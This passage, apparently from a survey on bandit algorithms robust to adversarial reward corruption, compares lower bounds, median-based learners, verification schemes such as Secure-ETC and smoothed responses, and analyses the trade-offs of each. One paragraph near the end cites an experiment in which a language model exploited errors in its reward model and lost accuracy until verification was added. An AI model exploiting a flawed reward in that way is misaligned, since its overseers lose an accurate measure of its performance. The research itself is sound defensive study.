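If a learner's regret without an attack is of order $T^\alpha$, an attack budget $C$ of the same order is therefore enough to force linear regret. Wang and colleagues derive two limits from this. If the regret is of order $T^\alpha + C^\beta$ for every budget, then $\beta$ must be at least $1/\alpha$, because $C^\beta$ must reach order $T$ when $C$ is of order $T^\alpha$. If the regret is of order $T^\alpha C^\beta$, then $\beta$ must be at least $1/\alpha - 1$. For $\alpha = 1/2$, the limits are $\sqrt T + C^2$ and $C\sqrt T$, which PE-WR and MS-SE-WR reach up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on $K$.

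For any $\beta$, no learner can guarantee regret of order $\log T + C^\beta$ against a strong attacker without knowing the budget $C$. Tsallis-INF achieves this bound with $\beta = 1$ against weak attackers, also without knowing $C$.

The next table shows the trade-off for strong attackers when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the number of arms and the gaps are fixed. It omits logarithmic factors except for UCB.

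| Learner | Clean regret | Budgets for which regret is provably sublinear |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | $\log T$ | Below order $\log T$ |
| PE-WR | $\sqrt T$ | Below order $\sqrt T$ |
| MS-SE-WR with Exp3.P | $T^{2/3}$ | Below order $T^{2/3}$ |
| SE-WR, assuming a budget $C_0$ | $\log T + C_0$ | Up to $C_0$, if $C_0$ is sublinear |

A site that wants protection against a strong attacker with a budget of $\sqrt T$ must therefore accept regret of about order $\sqrt T$ even when no attack occurs, whichever algorithm it chooses. Knowing the budget lets the site choose how much regret to accept for protection, but doesn't eliminate that regret.

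The trade-off can disappear when ordinary pulls provide more information. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* also shows that when contexts vary enough from round to round, a greedy algorithm with no deliberate exploration withstands strong attackers. The algorithm does not need to know the budget, and its regret bound grows only by a near-optimal additive term in $C$. The lower bound depends on the learner rarely pulling the arm that the attacker disguises, and varied contexts presumably avoid this problem by making almost every round informative.

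### Attacks that strike at random

Some models limit how often the attacker can act instead of limiting its total budget. *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack* (Guan, Ji and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who can alter the reward with a fixed probability $\rho$ in each round, regardless of which arm the learner pulls. In those rounds, the attacker can see the arm and replace the reward with any number. The learner can keep its regret at order $\log T$, even though the total alteration has no limit and the number of altered rounds grows in proportion to $T$.

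Guan and colleagues use the median of each arm's rewards instead of the average, because a single enormous false reward can badly distort an average. If the attacker alters fewer than half of an arm's rewards, the median stays within the range of the genuine rewards.

UCB remains vulnerable if the only change is to replace the average with the median. With probability $\rho$, the attacker can replace the best arm's first reward with an extremely low number. The median of one reward is that reward, so UCB never pulls the arm again and never collects the genuine rewards that would correct the median. Guan and colleagues' med-E-UCB therefore adds forced exploration, which guarantees every arm about $b\log t$ pulls by round $t$, for a constant $b$. Epsilon-greedy already has forced exploration, so their median-based version doesn't need to add it.

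The theorem requires $\rho$ to be smaller than a number $s$ that depends on how much the arms' reward distributions overlap. The reward that the best arm exceeds with probability $\tfrac12 + s$ must be higher than the reward that any other arm exceeds with probability only $\tfrac12 - s$. For normal rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, this means

$$\rho < \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right) - \frac12,$$

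where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If the gap equals $\sigma$, the learner tolerates attacks in up to 19% of rounds. If the gap is a tenth of $\sigma$, it tolerates only 2%.

The constant $b$ must be at least $2/(s-\rho)^2$, so the learner needs many more forced pulls as $\rho$ approaches $s$. For $s = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.1$, $b$ must be at least 50, which means at least about 700 forced pulls of each arm in a million rounds.

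This result is consistent with the trade-off between clean regret and attack cost, because this attacker can reach only a share $\rho$ of the best arm's few rewards, while a strong attacker with a budget can falsify all of them. The method also needs the arms' rewards to have different medians. On the news site, fewer than half of the visitors click on either article, so both medians are 0 and the learner can't tell the articles apart, even when nobody attacks.

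## What protects a learner when the attacker's budget is unlimited?

If an attacker can alter every reward, no learning algorithm can protect itself by processing those rewards differently. Suppose one of two articles has a click rate 0.2 higher than the other, and the attacker reports that nobody clicks on either. The learner's record looks the same whichever article is better, so its choices are the same too. In at least one of the two cases, it shows the worse article in at least half of the visits on average, which loses at least 100,000 clicks over a million visits.

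The learner therefore needs something the attacker can't change. Rangi and colleagues let it see a limited number of true rewards. Zuo relies on the learner's random choices, which an attacker who alters only rewards can't prevent. Only Rangi and colleagues' method works against an unlimited budget, because Zuo's guarantee requires the total change to the rewards to be sublinear in $T$.

### Secure-ETC

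In the model of Rangi and colleagues, the learner picks an arm and decides whether to verify the reward. A verified reward is always the true one. The learner could get it through a secure channel to the environment or an audit, but both are expensive, so it should verify rarely. The attacker can change any unverified reward to any value between 0 and 1.

Secure-ETC is a version of explore-then-commit, a simple type of bandit algorithm that first tests all the arms and then stays with one:

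1. Run a procedure that samples the arms until it can name the best one with an error probability of at most $1/T$. Verify every pull.
2. Pull the named arm in all remaining rounds and ignore its rewards.

The attacker can't influence the first step, and false rewards in the second step have no effect. A wrong choice adds at most $T$ to the regret and has probability at most $1/T$, so it adds at most 1 on average. With a suitable procedure, the expected number of verifications is $O(\sum_i \log T/\Delta_i^2)$, where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the best arm and arm $i$ and the sum runs over the suboptimal arms. The expected regret is $O(\sum_i \log T/\Delta_i)$, the same order as for UCB without an attack. A fixed number of pulls wouldn't be enough, because the number needed depends on the unknown gaps.

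For two arms, the learner can pull them alternately and stop when, after $n$ pulls of each, their averages differ by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{\pi^2n^2T}{6}}.$$

By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this rule ever identifies the worse arm as the better one is at most $1/T$. The next table shows when the rule stops in a million-round run if the averages equal the true means.

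| Gap between the arms | Verified rewards | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,370 | 137 |
| 0.1 | 6,070 | 303 |
| 0.02 | 186,000 | 1,860 |

With a gap of 0.2, the learner verifies about 0.14% of all rewards. A run of $10^{12}$ rounds would raise the number of verifications only to about 2,100. Shrinking the gap adds far more verifications than lengthening the run, because their number grows as $1/\Delta^2$ but only logarithmically with $T$.

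### Secure-UCB

Rangi and colleagues note that Secure-ETC might keep exploring until the last round, although this is unlikely. For readers who prefer an algorithm that mixes exploration and exploitation, they offer Secure-UCB. Its averages $\hat\mu_i$ and counts $N_i$ include only verified pulls:

1. Pull each arm once and verify the reward.
2. In every later round, pull the arm with the highest value of $\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{400\log T/N_i}$.
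3. Estimate the smallest gap cautiously. Take the arm whose lower confidence bound is highest, and subtract from that bound the highest upper confidence bound among the other arms. These bounds use the radius $\sqrt{3\log T/N_i}$. If the result is negative, set the estimate $\hat\Delta$ to 0.
4. Verify the reward and update the record if the pulled arm has $N_i \le 1200\log T/\hat\Delta^2$. Otherwise, discard the reward and change nothing.

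The constants ensure that the learner stops verifying only when it is pulling the best arm. With high probability, $\hat\Delta$ never exceeds the smallest true gap, so the limit in step 4 is at least $1200\log T/\Delta_i^2$ for every worse arm. The scores in step 2 hold such an arm to at most about $900\log T/\Delta_i^2$ pulls, so it never reaches the limit. By the theorem, Secure-UCB's regret and number of verifications are of the same order as Secure-ETC's, whatever the attacker does.

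In practice, Secure-UCB is also an explore-then-commit algorithm. An unverified pull does not change the numbers that determine the next pull, so after the first unverified pull the learner repeats the same arm until round $T$. Its constants also lead to many more verifications and much higher regret than Secure-ETC. With two arms, a gap of 0.2, a million rounds and averages equal to the true means, Secure-UCB verifies about 601,000 pulls of the better arm and 63,000 of the worse one before it commits. That is nearly 500 times as many verifications as Secure-ETC needs, and the regret is about 12,600 instead of 137. The upper bound in the proof is about 11 million verifications, more than the number of rounds.

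Both algorithms also need a unique best arm. If two arms are equally good, $\hat\Delta$ stays at 0 and Secure-UCB verifies every reward, while Secure-ETC can't identify a best arm. According to a footnote in the paper, all its conclusions hold with several best arms, but the limits on verification don't. A site could avoid the problem by stopping once the remaining difference between the arms is too small to matter.

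### The minimum number of verifications

A learner needs at least order $\log T$ verifications to keep its regret at order $\log T$. In the proof by Rangi and colleagues, the attacker reports 0 in every unverified round, so only the verified rewards carry information. After $n$ verifications, the learner still picks a wrong arm with probability at least about $e^{-nD}$. Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the arms' reward distributions, which measures how quickly they can be distinguished from samples. The regret over $T$ rounds is therefore at least of order $Te^{-nD}$, and keeping it at order $\log T$ requires $n$ to be at least about $\log T/D$.

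For articles with click rates of 40% and 20%, $\log T/D$ is about 150 over a million visits, so Secure-ETC's 1,370 verifications are about nine times this rough minimum.

The theorem needs two small corrections. It allows a learner that always pulls the first arm, which has no regret if that arm is best. The usual assumption that the learner must find the best arm in every problem rules this out. The theorem also uses the smallest $D$ over all pairs of arms, so two identical bad arms would make the required number infinite. Considering only pairs that include the best arm fixes this.

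### A fixed limit on verifications

The number of verifications that Secure-ETC needs depends on the gap, which nobody knows in advance. A site that sets a fixed limit $B$ can't be sure that it will be enough. Rangi and colleagues prove that with at most $B$ verifications and an unlimited attacker, every learner has regret of at least order

$$T\sqrt{\frac{K}{B}}$$

on some problem. In this problem, one randomly chosen arm has a mean of $1/2+\epsilon$ and the others have a mean of $1/2$. The attacker replaces every unverified reward with a fair coin toss. The proof sets $\epsilon = \frac14\sqrt{K/B}$, which is too small for $B$ verified rewards to reveal reliably. For two arms and a million rounds, the proof's constants give a regret of at least about 8,200 when $B=100$ and 820 when $B=10{,}000$.

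Without an attack, good algorithms keep their regret at order $\sqrt{KT}$ on every problem, however small the gaps. The lower bound above falls to this order only if $B$ is proportional to $T$, so full recovery in this sense is impossible when the limit on verifications is sublinear in $T$. Secure-ETC doesn't contradict this, because its guarantee is for a fixed gap and doesn't limit the number of verifications. If the gap were 0.0035, as in the problem for $B=10{,}000$, Secure-ETC would verify all one million rewards.

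The same theorem shows that regret plus the number of verifications is at least of order $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case. This bound matters to a site that pays about as much for one verification as it loses from one lost click.

A simple learner comes close to the lower bound against any attacker. With two arms and $B=10{,}000$ verifications, it can verify 5,000 pulls of each arm, commit to the arm with the higher average and ignore all later rewards. By Hoeffding's inequality, its expected regret over a million rounds is at most about 6,100, even if a strong attacker alters every other reward.

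### Secure-BARBAR

When the attacker's budget $C$ is also limited, the learner can benefit from unverified rewards too. Secure-BARBAR adds verification to BARBAR, the algorithm from the previous section that re-estimates every gap after each epoch:

1. Give each arm an equal share of the $B$ verifications.
2. Run BARBAR's epochs and verify each arm's pulls until its share runs out. Keep the average of the verified rewards.
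3. At the end of each later epoch, compare the arm's average in that epoch with its verified average. If they differ by more than chance would explain, move the epoch's average to the edge of the plausible range.
4. Estimate the gaps from these corrected averages and plan the next epoch as BARBAR does.

False rewards can still shift an estimate, but never far from the verified average. If the number of arms and the gaps are fixed, the regret against a weak attacker is at most of order

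$$\min\left\{C,\ \frac{T}{\sqrt B}\right\}$$

up to logarithmic factors and terms. Without verification, no algorithm can avoid regret of order $C$. Ignoring constants, 10,000 verifications in a million rounds would limit the damage to 10,000 even if the attacker's budget were 500,000.

The constants are far too large for this guarantee to be practical. With two arms, failure probabilities of 0.05 and a million rounds, the second term in the proof is larger than a million for every possible $B$. The proof also adds $B$ to the regret, but the theorem omits this term.

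Like BARBAR's guarantee, this one covers only weak attackers. Rangi and colleagues outline a similar result for strong attackers whose budget the learner knows. For an unknown budget, they leave open whether limited verification can improve on regret of order $C^2$. The simple learner above improves on it when $C$ is large, since its regret doesn't depend on $C$, but its regret is no lower when $C$ is small.

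### Later work on verification

*Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) extends the idea to teams of learners that share information. If the attacker's budget is proportional to the team's total number of pulls, the team can't have sublinear regret without clean data. About $K\log(\cdot)/\Delta^2$ verified rewards for the whole team are enough to restore learning, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap. In simulations with 20 arms, regret fell sharply once the number of verifications passed this threshold. Each learner can recommend an arm and attach a confidence interval based only on verified rewards, so the others can reject recommendations that rest on false data.

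Other recent papers use verification when easily obtained feedback is unreliable, even without an attacker. *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback* (Wu, 2026) studies a learner that tunes AI systems under a strict limit on trusted evaluations. The learner sees an easy-to-obtain diagnostic after each choice and can wait for a case where a trusted evaluation is likely to be informative. Waiting saves trusted evaluations, but the learner may have to use a poor configuration for longer.

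Wang (2026, not one of the Wangs cited in earlier sections), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, proves that verification is necessary in reinforcement learning when two environments look alike but have opposite outcomes. In one experiment, a language model learned arithmetic from a reward model with exploitable errors. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 32% when training used only the reward model. Accuracy reached 98%, as high as with full verification, when training also verified 5% of responses and used those responses to correct the reward model's scores.

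### Smoothed responses

Zuo's method needs no verified rewards, but has a less ambitious aim. As the previous section explained, a strong attacker with a sublinear budget can force linear regret on any learner whose clean regret is sublinear. Zuo therefore measures the learner by its competitive ratio, the share of the best possible reward that it collects. Write $\mathrm{OPT}=T\mu^*$ for the expected reward of always pulling the best arm, and $\mathrm{REW}=\sum_t\mu_{I_t}$ for the true mean rewards of the arms the learner pulls. A learner has a competitive ratio of $1-\varepsilon$ if

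$$\mathrm{REW} \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{OPT} - o(T).$$

Zuo proves that, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$ the designer chooses, two algorithms satisfy this inequality with probability at least $1-1/T$ for large $T$. The attacker is strong, and its budget must be $o(T)$, but the learner doesn't need to know that budget. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1 both before and after the attack.

A competitive ratio close to 1 is a much weaker guarantee than low regret. If the ratio is 0.99 and 40% of visitors click on the best article, the learner may lose 4,000 clicks in every million visits. It could settle permanently on another article with a 39.6% click rate. Rangi and colleagues would count such an attack as successful, because regret grows linearly with the number of visits.

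The first algorithm, the smoothed myopic response, pulls the arm with the highest average most of the time and every other arm with a small constant probability $\rho$. This is epsilon-greedy with a constant exploration rate of $K\rho$. After an initial period, every arm has at least $\rho t/2$ pulls by round $t$, so altering rewards by a total of $C$ can move an arm's average by at most $2C/(\rho t)$. Once $t$ is well above $C/(\rho\Delta_i)$, the attack can no longer keep arm $i$'s average above the best arm's. From then on, the learner loses reward mainly by exploring, which it does in a share $(K-1)\rho$ of the rounds. Setting $\rho=\varepsilon/K$ keeps this loss below $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{OPT}$, apart from random fluctuations.

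Zuo borrows the second algorithm, quantal response, from behavioral economics, where it describes people who usually but not always choose the better option. It pulls arm $i$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\lambda\,\frac{\hat\mu_i}{\max_j\hat\mu_j}\right).$$

The paper gives two different values for $\lambda$, and a larger value means less exploration. The printed algorithm uses $\lambda=2\ln(K/\varepsilon)$, which is too small for some targets. For example, with two arms and $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\lambda$ is about 10.6. If the worse arm's mean is 12% below the better arm's, the learner pulls the worse arm in 22% of rounds and loses 2.6% of the best possible reward, when the target is at most 1%.

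With the proof's choice of $\lambda=2K/\varepsilon$, the learner eventually achieves the ratio but can take far too long to recover from an attack. For two arms and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\lambda$ is 40, and an attacker who sets the best arm's first few rewards to 0 can make the learner pull that arm in fewer than one in $10^{17}$ rounds. The smoothed myopic response avoids this problem because its exploration rate doesn't depend on the averages.

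### How much exploration is enough?

Zuo simulated both algorithms for 100,000 rounds on two arms with mean rewards of 0.5 and 0.2. Whenever the better arm gave a reward of 1, the attacker changed it to 0, up to a budget of 1,000. More exploration helped the learner find the better arm sooner but made it lose more reward in the long run.

Expected rewards give a sense of the size of this trade-off for the smoothed myopic response. The attacker's budget lasts for about 2,000 pulls of the better arm. The learner then needs 1,333 genuine rewards from that arm before the arm's average rises above 0.2.

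| Exploration probability $\rho$ | Rounds until recovery | Share of the best possible reward in 100,000 rounds | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 167,000 | 41% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 67,000 | 61% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 33,000 | 78% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 17,000 | 82% | 88% |

With $\rho=0.02$, the run ends before the learner recovers, and the learner does hardly better than if it had always pulled the worse arm. The best choice of $\rho$ therefore depends on the attacker's budget and the horizon, although the theorem requires neither.

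### What each defence asks of the operator

Verification requires a trusted source of rewards that the operator can consult during the run. Smoothed responses require only a change to how the learner picks arms, but the operator gives up some reward in every round. The next table compares the expected results of the two defenses for two articles with click rates of 40% and 20% over a million visits. Both learners start with no earlier data.

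| | Secure-ETC | Smoothed myopic response, $\rho=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Verified rewards | 1,370 | None |
| Regret without an attack | 137 | 10,000 |
| Regret with an attack budget of 1,000 | 137 | 28,000 |
| Regret with an unlimited attack budget | 137 | 190,000 |

In the last row, the attacker can leave most rewards unchanged. The smoothed learner shows the better article about 50,000 times, and deleting just over 10,000 of that article's clicks, slightly more than half, keeps the worse article ahead throughout.

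Secure-ETC is the better choice when verification is practical and click rates are stable. On a real news site, however, articles lose readers as they age, and Secure-ETC ignores all rewards after committing to an article, so it would keep recommending that article even as its click rate fell. The operator would have to repeat the verification from time to time. The smoothed learner keeps collecting data, but it would also react slowly because it averages rewards over the whole run.

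Zuo acknowledges that there may be a better measure of robustness than the competitive ratio. Rangi and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound for a fixed number of verifications covers only the worst possible gap. They also suggest studying a weaker form of verification that tells the learner whether a reward is false but not what the true reward was. For clicks, where the true reward is 0 or 1, this would work just as well if the altered reward must also be 0 or 1, because a false 0 can only have been a 1. For rewards with many possible values, if an attacker altered every one, the learner could detect false rewards but would never learn a true one.
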